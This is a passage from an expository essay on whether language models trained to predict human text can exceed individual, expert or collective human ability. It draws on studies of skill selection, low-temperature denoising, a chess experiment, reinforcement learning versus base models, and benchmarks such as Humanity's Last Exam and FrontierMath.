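- The training data covers every question on the test. Where nobody has answered a question, there is no average to reproduce, and the result depends on how the model generalises.
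- The model fits the data perfectly, with unlimited examples. Real models only come close, and their deviations can make the answers worse or better than the average.
- The score depends on one answer at a time. The calculation in step 3 stops working if the system gets several attempts and only the best one counts.

The last of these is easy to overlook. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and one source always gets the same 70 right. A second source gets the other 30 right, plus 20 of the 70. A faithful sampler always gets the 20 questions that both sources can answer and is right half the time on the other 80, so it scores 60 on average. With two attempts per question, the same predictor, sampled in the same way, succeeds on each of those 80 with probability 0.75 and scores 80 on average. The better source would repeat its answers on a second attempt and still score 70, so the sampler now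 outscores both sources.

Proposition 1 therefore describes a real cap, but it applies only if the system samples at its original temperature and the questions don't reveal who would be likely to answer them. Anyone who relies on the proposition has to show that both conditions hold, and the second rarely will for text that people chose to write. When the cap applies, the reference level is the best source in the training data. As with transcendence, the breadth of the test determines whether that means an individual or an expert.

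### What the text contains

Language models might also be limited by what text leaves out. In *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, a discussion paper mainly for economists, Askitas (2025) compares them to the statistical models that forecast a series of numbers from its past values. While Volkswagen was secretly cheating on emissions tests, for example, no forecast based on its past share prices could have predicted the crash that followed the disclosure, because the cheating had left no trace in those prices. Askitas argues that a language model likewise cannot predict a truly novel idea that nobody has yet expressed, because the idea has left no statistical trace.

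This would put the cap at the collective, or slightly lower, at what people have written down. The comparison works well for facts like Volkswagen's secret, because nobody can work out a hidden fact from text unrelated to it. Ideas are often different, because the information needed to reach an idea may be in print even when the idea is not. In the lorry example, nobody had recorded that the empty lorry weighed 8 tonnes, but the figure followed from Ana's and Ben's measurements. Askitas accepts that models produce sentences nobody has written before, but regards them as unsurprising extensions of existing patterns. To show that this causes a cap, he would need to show that important discoveries never come from extending or combining what is already in print.

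Cunningham is more optimistic about what text makes possible. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* he lists five ways in which a model trained on people's answers can do better than the people:

| Mechanism | How the model gets ahead |
|---|---|
| Noise | People's answers scatter, and a model that consistently gives the typical answer avoids the scatter. |
| Specialization | People write mostly about what they know, so the model answers each question roughly as a specialist would. |
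| Interpolation | The model combines what different people recorded and answers a question that none of them could. |
| Priors | The model's built-in expectations about patterns suit the subject better than people's do, so it picks up regularities they missed. |
| Tacit knowledge | The model learns judgements that people make but can't explain, and someone uses it to search for things that people would judge highly. |

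Cunningham thinks a model needs one of the last three mechanisms to beat pooled knowledge, meaning what the best person on each question knows. Those three could therefore take a model past a cap at the collective level.

His example for priors implies that the same weights would give a human-level answer to one prompt and a superhuman answer to another. A model might be trained on centuries of astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as an astronomer would, and so miss the cycle. If the prompt is instead the beginning of an observation, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the best continuation is Venus's actual position. A test that only asks questions could therefore miss the superhuman ability.

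Cunningham knew of no clear case of superior priors in a language model when he wrote this in 2023 and early 2024. His evidence for tacit knowledge was better but had complications. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and people then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. But the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted, and the training went beyond prediction because it rewarded summaries that people liked.

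Cunningham's mathematical model also covers cases in which a language model does worse than the people whose text it learned from. If people write down only part of what they have observed, a model trained on their text will tend to do worse than they do on what they left out. If they write confidently about subjects they don't know, the model learns a mix of knowledge and guesswork and does worse than each person on the subject that person knows. He therefore attributes much of language models' success to people's habit of writing about what they know. He expects trouble with subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the most talkative people are often the least accurate.

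Text may leave out things that people know but seldom put into words. A cook may know by touch when dough is ready, and members of a community may recognise its in-jokes without being able to define them. If text does leave out such knowledge, a model trained only on text would lack something that some humans know, and so would fall short of humanity's pooled knowledge.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something close to this in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They took 1,270 concepts that people use when judging jokes, stories, news pages, peer reviews and similar texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. For each concept, one language model received a description and labelled a set of texts "yes" or "no". A second model saw only the texts and labels, and wrote down the rule it inferred from them. The researchers then applied both the original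 description and the inferred rule to new texts and measured how closely the two sets of labels agreed, treating agreement as a sign that the second model had learned the concept.

They repeated this with pairs drawn from 14 models, ranging from about 1 billion to 73 billion weights, and looked at how agreement changed as the models became more capable. Their threshold was the agreement their best models reached on simple rules a computer can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. Agreement reached the threshold for 321 concepts, was still rising with the strongest models for 884, and levelled off below the threshold for the remaining 65, about 5% of the total.

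Those 65 concepts, such as a comedian's persona across a body of work or a community's in-jokes, tended to depend on who wrote a text and for whom. Neither adding examples to the description nor showing the second model three times as many labelled texts made much difference. All 65 also stayed below the threshold with GPT-5.6, which is far stronger than the original 14 models. Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of the concepts, and people agreed moderately or well on 28 of them. For example, trained annotators largely agree on whom a dark-humour meme is mocking.

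The experiment tests whether one model can convey a concept to another, so it doesn't measure what text leaves out. A concept could fail the test even if the internet were full of discussions of it. How often a concept's name appears in Dolma, the open text collection, didn't predict when models acquired it. That counts somewhat against the idea that missing text is to blame, although the researchers call this measure coarse. The human figures aren't quite comparable with the models' because they come from people who labelled texts directly, rather than reconstructing a rule from someone else's labels. Among the concepts that models could convey or were on course to convey, people agreed poorly on 53% of those with published studies, so there is also a gap in the other direction. The concepts all come from creative and qualitative work, and Spangher and colleagues don't know whether factual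 concepts behave in the same way.

The study does support a more limited suspicion, that some social knowledge is hard for current models to acquire and that making them larger may not help. If the cause is that the knowledge never reached the training text, models would be capped below the collective on those tasks. Ordinary members of the community, not just experts, could be above that cap, so a model could do worse on these tasks than most of the relevant individuals while its knowledge remained far broader than theirs.

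### Later training and the base model

Suppose developers train a system on text, then reward it for correct proofs, and it proves a theorem that no mathematician had been able to prove. This result doesn't by itself refute the view that prediction alone stops at the expert level, because the rewards may have supplied the missing ability. Cunningham points out, for example, that game programs that become superhuman by playing against themselves learn from who won rather than by imitating anyone. The proof would refute a cap on pure predictors only if the later training had brought out something that the base model could already do.

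Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about how often that is the case. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind in which a computer checks the answer. Their measure is called pass@k. A model gets k attempts at a problem and passes if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

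pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Under this formula, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of over 99%. A base model might solve each of two problems 2% of the time, and reinforcement learning might then raise its success rate to 90% on one and lower it to zero on the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts, the trained model averages 50% and the base model 99%. The training has made the model much more useful, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

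Yue and colleagues found this pattern on all their benchmarks in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but their base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the score on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the score with 256 attempts fell.

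Lucky guesses might explain such a result, because a model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning. The researchers therefore read the base model's working on the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 24 of 25 had at least one properly reasoned solution. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard competition for school students, 5 of 6 did, not counting one unclear case. Guessing is hardly possible in programming, because the code has to pass a series of tests. The researchers also found that the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

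They conclude that this kind of training makes a model find its correct answers more reliably but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to predict the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. The smaller model solved problems that its own base model could not, however many attempts they were allowed. Distillation is itself next-token prediction, so the smaller model improved because it had better text to learn from, and that text came from a machine. A cap that depends on human authorship no longer applies once developers train on the output of other models.

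The paper describes a limit set by the base model, which may be above or below any given human, so it doesn't support a human-level cap. Its finding makes it easier to argue against a cap on pure predictors. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has, then the base model could have produced every superhuman answer the trained system gives, given enough attempts. In that case, the proof of the theorem would count against the cap after all. If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, a cap on pure predictors may survive, but it no longer limits the systems people use.

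This study doesn't establish either conclusion for today's strongest systems. It tested open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, using training methods from early 2025. Yue and colleagues write about current methods and leave open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 improved the results slightly. Only the mathematics experiments started from true base models. The programming and image experiments started from models that had already had some later training, so those results are weaker evidence of what prediction alone can do.

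*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can carry a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum, in which the developers control which problems the model meets and when. A curriculum might matter because training with verifiable rewards strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, there is no success to strengthen, and the model may never start learning to solve it. If the model first masters easier problems of the same kind, it may then be able to solve the hard one occasionally, and the rewards can build on that. The base model might practically never show an ability built up in stages like this.

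The two sides can mean different things by "practically never." As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, typing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct proof, so with unlimited attempts every model would appear to have every ability. Limiting the attempts can hide an ability the model does have. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256 attempts, and a 63% chance within 10,000. If it failed at 256, the trained model's success would look like a new ability. Both sides would have to agree on the number of attempts before the test.

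## Testing a cap at the individual: breadth of knowledge

A cap at the level of one person is the easiest to refute, because a model's knowledge only has to cover more subjects than that of any one person who wrote its training text. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities matters little here, because models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pre-training.

That breadth is of little use unless the model answers a question about ciphers as a cryptographer would, rather than as the average web user would.

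### Skill selection

Abreu and colleagues call the mechanism skill selection. Their mixture formula implies that a question shifts the prediction towards what the people most likely to write about it would say, which helps if those people also know the subject. Lawyers, for example, are more likely than cryptographers to comment on a question of law, so the prediction shifts towards lawyers' answers even without labels showing which writers are lawyers.

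Their Theorem 2.1 gives a condition for the simplest case, which has two experts, a and b. Let r_x(f_a) be the average score that expert a earns on question x, and g(a|x) the probability that a text containing x came from a. The model can outscore both experts only if

E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where E is the average over the test questions. The first bracket is how much better a is than b on a question, and the second is how much more a writes about it. Their product is positive when the better expert writes more and negative when the worse one does. The better expert must therefore tend to write more, and this matters most on questions where the two differ a lot.

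The proof takes only a few lines. On question x, a perfect predictor scores the average of the two experts' scores, weighted by how much each writes:

g(a|x) · r_x(f_a) + g(b|x) · r_x(f_b)

Subtracting each expert's own score gives the model's lead over that expert:

- lead over a: E[g(b|x) · (r_x(f_b) − r_x(f_a))]
- lead over b: E[g(a|x) · (r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b))]

If the model beats both experts, both leads are positive, and so is their sum. The sum is the expression in the theorem.

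Suppose half of a test is on law and half on cryptography. A lawyer gets 90% of the law questions right and 30% of the others, and a cryptographer does the reverse, so each scores 60% overall. The model's score depends on who writes the text:

| Share of the text on each subject that its specialist writes | Model's score | Value of the theorem's expression |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 60% | 0 |
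| 20% | 42% | −0.36 |

The middle row matches the case in Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1, so the model beats neither expert. In the top row, the model beats both people over the whole test but gets only 78% of the law questions right, against the lawyer's 90%. Skill selection can therefore let a model outscore every individual on the whole test while it still scores below the expert in every field.

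The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better on every question and wrote most of the text on each, the expression would be positive, but the cryptographer's answers would still lower the model's score below the lawyer's.

### An invented world with thousands of specialisms

Abreu and colleagues then tested whether a real network behaves this way. They took the structure of a graph derived from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had a language model replace the people, places and other entities with fictional ones. The facts were therefore all new to GPT-2, the small model they trained. They divided the facts into 5,000 clusters as possible areas of expertise and created simulated experts, each of which knew either 1% or 10% of the graph. When an expert didn't know a fact, it held a false version that swapped one entity for another of the same type, such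 as one country for another.

The experts produced short paragraphs about entities. An expert included a given fact with probability

p = α · s + (1 − α)

where s is the expert's accuracy in that fact's cluster and α measures how closely experts keep to their own fields. At α = 1, an expert never writes about a cluster it knows nothing about. At α = 0, it would write about everything equally.

The researchers varied α between 0.8 and 1. At 0.8, an expert who knows 1% of the facts perfectly and nothing else writes mostly false statements. If 10,000 facts come up, 100 of them within the expert's field, the expert writes down those 100 correctly and a fifth of the other 9,900 incorrectly. That makes 1,980 false statements, about 95% of the expert's output.

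The researchers trained GPT-2 on a million of these paragraphs for ten passes, then asked it to complete every fact in the true graph. With enough experts, its accuracy was nearly perfect, whether each expert knew 10% of the graph or only 1%. It could therefore complete roughly ten or a hundred times as many facts as any single expert knew. Accuracy also rose consistently with α. The training used only next-token prediction, so the result applies directly to a cap on base models.

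The number of experts matters because somebody has to know each fact. If n experts each know a random share c of the facts, the share that at least one of them knows is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

When c is 1%, a hundred experts cover about 63% of the graph and five hundred cover more than 99%. A model with near-perfect accuracy has therefore matched the experts' pooled knowledge but not exceeded it. Completing the facts also requires memory more than reasoning.

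The false facts are also random substitutions, which makes the set-up easier than the real world in one respect. The experts' mistakes are likely to be spread over many wrong answers while the true answer keeps recurring, so some of the model's success may come from errors cancelling out. Abreu and colleagues observe that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, which is a harder case than random error.

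### When the least informed write most

Skill selection fails on a topic if the people who know least about it write most of the text. Abreu and colleagues say the effect is guaranteed only if experts write more often about topics inside their field than about topics outside it. Cunningham expects trouble of this kind with conspiracy theories.

Suppose believers in a worthless cure write nine out of ten of the pages that discuss it, because doctors don't think it worth their time. A model that samples answers in the same proportions as those pages will endorse the cure nine times in ten. Lowering the temperature will make it endorse the cure even more often, because the believers all give the same wrong answer, and that answer is the most probable one. A lower temperature helps when errors are spread across many different answers. On this topic the model would do worse than an ordinary person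 who had asked a doctor.

This failure is weak evidence for a cap at the individual, because a model can be worse than one person on a particular topic and still be better than that person overall, which the cap rules out. To support the cap, such failures would have to be common enough to cancel the model's advantage on the thousands of subjects where specialists write most of the text.

The wording of the question can also change the result, as in Cunningham's Venus example. The same model might answer a casual question with the believers' view and a question in clinical vocabulary with the doctors' view.

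### One answer or many prompts

If a model answers like the kind of person the prompt sounds like, each answer might draw on only about as much knowledge as one person has. In an online discussion of this possibility, one participant suggested that the simplest way for a very large model to represent many people's writing might be to combine a single idealised, superhuman reasoner with memorised constraints for particular groups, such as their biases and gaps in their knowledge. The participant called this speculative and had considered it for only a minute or two. The suggestion was based on a theory that very large networks generalise well because they store a simple rule plus a lookup table of exceptions. Another participant objected that a model that had learned the rule without the exceptions should then be more intelligent than later models that predict better.

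Someone else replied that a version of the idea has to be true for factual knowledge, because a large model has read and memorised more of Wikipedia than any human. Any single prompt may produce an imitation of someone with limited knowledge, but all possible prompts together would draw out more than one person knows. A sceptic would have to claim that no prompt and no further training could ever draw out more than a human-sized subset, which is a sweeping claim with a heavy burden of proof. The answer was that the sceptic could make a weaker claim, that perhaps no single prompt gives access to everything and some knowledge comes out only when the prompt reads as if, say, an American gun-rights activist had written it.

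Both points can be true, but the second can't defend a cap at the individual. People also answer one question at a time, and an examiner finds out how broad someone's knowledge is by asking many questions. A system that answers one question as a lawyer would and the next as an ornithologist would has done something no single human can do. The objection that some human could have given each answer compares the system with people's pooled knowledge rather than with an individual's.

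Knowledge that a model reveals only under certain phrasings is a more serious problem for users, who may not know which phrasings work. A test should therefore fix the wording of its instructions in advance, so that nobody can search for the phrasing that works on each question. A model might also fail to combine its knowledge when one question needs two specialists at once. Abreu and colleagues point out that if the model writes down the intermediate fact, the question becomes one of skill selection again, because each step needs only one specialist's fact.

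### Whether models can put on human limits

If models stored a superhuman reasoner plus human constraints, we might expect them to be able to apply those constraints on request. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) tested this for memory in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*. They gave ten memory tasks to 50 American participants recruited online and to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and models with only 8 billion weights. The tasks included repeating a list of digits, retelling a short story and describing routes on a map that was no longer visible.

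With plain instructions, the models scored near the maximum on all ten tasks. On the digit task, every model perfectly recalled lists of up to 20 digits, while humans averaged 6.88. Small models did about as well as large ones.

The researchers then told the models to behave like a human participant in a psychology experiment, and in a further version reminded them that humans have limited memory and make mistakes. They rated the resemblance from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model's scores had the same distribution as the humans'. On the digit task, the first instruction didn't change the resemblance for any model, while the reminder increased it for a few, one of them by 0.55. On a task about who currently lives in which city, both instructions reduced GPT-5.4's resemblance by 0.13. Story retelling was the only task that improved consistently across many models.

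Wang and colleagues got better results with a mechanical restriction. They made the model summarise the material in at most four notes and then answer from the notes alone, matching the common estimate that human working memory holds about four chunks. On the digit task this raised the resemblance by as much as 0.61, though the models didn't always forget the same things as people. The difference matters to anyone who uses a model as a stand-in for students. When the researchers asked unmodified frontier models which documents students would remember best, the models predicted that students would answer every question correctly.

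The study counts against the idea that a model trained to imitate people's writing inherits their limits. A model that learns from people who forget can still access the exact wording of what it has just read. However, the study tested finished products, whose later training rewards accurate answers. That training may make it harder for a model to imitate a forgetful person, so a base model might respond differently. The study also measures memory for something just read, not knowledge from training. Finally, it compares models with ordinary participants, and people who train for memory competitions can recall far more than 20 digits.

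### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a useful test of breadth because it covers far more subjects than anyone studies. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe the exam's 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote them, an average of two or three questions each. Most contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, computer science 10%, physics 9%, the humanities and social sciences 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4% and other subjects 9%.

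One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. Another asks the reader to translate the Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone. A third asks which syllables are closed in a verse of the Psalms, based on recent research into how medieval scholars pronounced Hebrew. Every question has a short, checkable answer. About a quarter are multiple choice, with at least five options, and 14% require interpreting an image.

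The organisers accepted only questions that the leading models of the time failed to answer correctly. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to write such questions, and about 13,000 succeeded. Reviewers with graduate degrees then refined these and selected the final set. The organisers also tried to exclude questions that a web search could answer. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), they looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool but not without one, checked each by hand and removed those that were easy to look up.

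Because of this filter, the low scores at launch in January 2025 were poor evidence for any cap. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its stronger o1 model scored 8%. Someone who knew none of the answers could expect to score up to about 5% by guessing on the multiple-choice questions.

Scores then rose quickly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4% by February 2026. In September 2026 the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. By November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on it, 80.2%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 72.2%. The question sets differ, so the gap between 48.4% and 80.2% isn't a reliable measure of progress.

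Such scores are far outside one person's range. A mathematician who answered every mathematics question on the full exam correctly, from category theory to graph theory, but knew nothing else would score 41%. Guessing at the multiple-choice questions in other subjects would add about three points if they are as common there as in the exam overall. Even with those points, this impossible mathematician would score below Gemini 3 Deep Think. Live Science gives a figure of 90% for human experts in their own fields, without citing a source. At that rate, the mathematician's total before guessing would be 37%.

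A high score on the newer subset, HLE-Diamond, is even harder to get from a single specialism. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a testing firm's description of its methods, lists 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions in the subset. A model with 802 correct answers must have at least 302 in each half. Someone with a library and several years to study might also do well, but that would compare the model with a person who had time to learn the subjects.

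Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, object that developers tune their models to do well on such leaderboards, and that rising scores show only that models have become better at this kind of question. They add that passing a bar exam is good evidence that a person will make a competent lawyer, but not that a model can counsel a nervous client. The exam measures knowledge in many fields and not the ability to practise in them, so "breadth" here means only breadth of knowledge. The first objection is a reason to treat the exact scores with caution, particularly since the questions have been public since 2025 and some may have entered the training data. The organisers keep a private set of questions to detect this. But the scores would have to be enormously inflated for the cap to hold, because one person would probably score far below even the 41% of the imaginary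 mathematician.

A model with this much breadth can still fail at things nearly everyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary problems, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time, over repeated runs and closely related versions of a problem. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception. These failures show that the models aren't better than a person at everything, but their breadth of knowledge is still enough to refute a cap at the individual.

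The exam can't test a cap at the collective in the same way. Contributors had to submit a detailed solution with each question, so their pooled score is 100% by definition. Their true score is probably somewhat lower, since FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. But a model that gives the right answer where the official one is wrong loses a mark, and even a perfect score would only equal the contributors' own.

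## Testing a cap at the expert: depth in one field

In the example of the lawyer and the cryptographer, the model won on the whole test but lost to the lawyer on the law questions. A cap at the expert would mean that the model can't beat the lawyer on those questions. A model that imitates the right specialist for each question can at best equal that specialist. To break the cap, it has to improve on the specialist's answers, most simply by leaving out the mistakes.

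### How low temperature turns a predictor into a vote

Suppose 11 judges answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. Each judge is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are:

P(majority right) = Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11,k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.753

Here C(11,k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 11. The majority is right about 75% of the time, although no single judge does better than 60%. With 101 such judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

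A perfect predictor of these judges gives each answer a probability equal to the share of judges who chose it. If seven of the eleven said yes, "yes" gets 64%. Sampling at temperature 1 amounts to picking a judge at random, so the model is right 60% of the time, in line with Proposition 1. With the same weights, it always gives the majority's answer near temperature zero and is right 75% of the time. Abreu and colleagues call this effect skill denoising. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at low enough temperatures beats every source if and only if always giving the most probable answer does.

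Voting adds no accuracy if all 11 judges learned from the same textbook and make the same mistakes. The majority is then right 60% of the time, like each of them. If they share a misconception about one question in five, the majority can never get above 80%, however many judges join. Voting can also lower accuracy. When each judge is independently right only 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

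A model can outperform its source even without a crowd. Zhang and colleagues also consider a single source who knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random. Suppose she picks at random 30% of the time, from ten possible answers. She then gives the right answer 73% of the time, since a random pick is right one time in ten, and each wrong answer 3% of the time. A model that always gives her most frequent answer makes no mistakes.

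Voting is less likely to beat an outstanding individual. If a judge who is right 90% of the time replaces one of the 11, the majority is right about 81% of the time. That is better than each of the other ten judges but worse than the new one, whom they can outvote. So denoising may make a model better than the typical specialist in a field but still worse than the best.

In another proof, Zhang and colleagues imagine specialists who answer perfectly in their own fields and guess at random elsewhere. Low temperature lets a model beat every one of them, but only on a test that covers at least two of the fields.

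### The chess experiment

The idea comes from a chess experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They started from about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023 and trained small language models, with 50 million weights each, to predict the written record of a game. The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings, which are higher for stronger players. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

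Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strengths. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. The third model did not surpass the players it was trained on.

Weak players often play sensibly for a while and then blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move remains the most common one in most positions, and a model at low temperature will play it. The researchers checked this on 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to the lowest setting raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per position. The gain was more than five points in some positions but small in most.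 The model also chose Stockfish's top move about 30% of the time, up from 23%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model gained nothing because a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. If so, 1500 players would tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote can't remove a mistake that most voters share. The researchers compared players' choices in the same position and found less variety in the stronger groups. They could do this only for positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

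This account is plausible, but three models are not much evidence for it. If something else stopped these models near 1500, such as their small size or the difficulty of playing without a board, the results would look much the same.

The "experts" in the data included beginners, and 1500 is far below chess masters, who are usually rated 2200 or more. Stockfish's lowest level, at about 1550, was slightly stronger than the model trained on players rated up to 1000. The experiment refutes the simplest cap argument by showing that a pure predictor can outplay everyone it learned from, but it gives no reason to expect that a model trained on masters would outplay masters.

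### A hundred poor sources

Abreu and colleagues later tested denoising in their invented world of fictional facts. This time each simulated expert knew a random share of the facts rather than a specialism, held false versions of the rest and wrote about everything equally. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the trained model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

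Sources that were right only 20% of the time could still pick the true answer by vote, because these questions had many possible wrong answers. About 20 of the 100 sources give the true answer to a typical question. If the other 80 are spread evenly over 40 false answers, each false answer gets two votes, and the true answer wins with 20. On yes-or-no questions, a vote among the same sources would almost always be wrong.

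The model did about four times as well as any of its sources, but not as well as their pooled knowledge, because 100 such sources together know practically every fact. The researchers also designed the sources' errors to be independent. In a real field, specialists take the same courses and read the same journals, so the mistakes they still make may be shared. Denoising should help most where experts err through inattention or fatigue, and least where the whole field is wrong.

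### Building an expert baseline

Chess ratings place people and programs on one scale. Most fields have no such scale, so researchers who want to compare a model with experts have to recruit experts and test them. The experts' score is called a human baseline. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in the position paper *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They argue that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure the difference between people and models reliably.

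*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what a developer should disclose, including the number of people tested, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgement.

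These details can change the result considerably. For the MIT mathematics competition, Epoch AI would have liked teams of only experts. Most teams were about half undergraduates, and none had specialists in all four advanced subjects, so the average probably understates what a full team of experts could do. But the organisers wanted to measure reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, so they chose problems to suit the participants' backgrounds, which favoured the humans. A human baseline is of little use if the participants have no reason to try, so the organisers offered prizes of up to $1,000 to the best teams and paid the other participants $150 each.

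Epoch AI then estimated how the teams would have done on the full benchmark, which had a different mix of difficulty. Reweighting the results raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30%, and the pooled score of all the teams from 35% to 52%. Epoch AI could check the method only on o4-mini, for which it predicted 37%, almost twice the 19% the model actually scored on the full benchmark.

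Comparing a model with "the best expert" also creates a statistical problem. If 20 equally good experts each answer 50 questions, and each would be right 70% of the time in the long run, luck alone will spread their scores, and the highest will typically be around 82%. A model that scores 78% would then fall short of the top score despite exceeding every expert's long-run accuracy. Researchers can avoid this by testing the top scorer again on new questions. The opposite error is to test two or three experts and assume that the field has nobody better.

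Mistakes in a human-written test can hide superhuman answers, a risk that also affects Humanity's Last Exam. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the questions in FrontierMath, the benchmark behind the MIT competition, but mistakes were still common. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the final figure at 42% of the whole set.

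Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and removed another seven. If each of those faults had made a correct answer count as wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version. At least one fault did lower models' scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the grading program had mishandled one problem that GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had solved. Any apparent ceiling in the old scores was therefore partly due to errors in the test.

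### Experts on exam questions

The comparisons that follow all involve finished systems, so a win over experts is only indirect evidence against a cap on pure predictors.

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein, Hou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Experts, who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the subject of the question, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled non-experts, such as physicists answering biology questions, had full access to the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average, but got only 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

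Most developers now report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The designers kept a question in this subset only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. Those experts' scores can't serve as a fair baseline, because the questions they got wrong were left out. OpenAI recruited new experts with doctorates, who scored about 70%, and its o1 model scored 78% in 2024. By the end of 2025 the leading models were above 90%.

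These models have clearly beaten the typical specialist with a doctorate at short multiple-choice questions in the specialist's own subject. Such questions can't show whether a model beats the best specialist, because each was written by someone who knew the answer, and a model can only agree with that person. The gap between 65% and 74% also suggests that much of the experts' shortfall was carelessness, which denoising removes.

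FrontierMath Tier 4 is much harder. Its problems are at research level, and a system submits only a final answer, which is usually very hard to guess. Epoch AI says a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September 2026. The model then solved the last problem no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

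OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see part of it, which raises the suspicion that leaked answers have helped its models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives some evidence against this for an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. The model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI could not see, the reverse of what leaked answers would produce. Both sets of problems are small, and the results don't show how Astra obtained its score.

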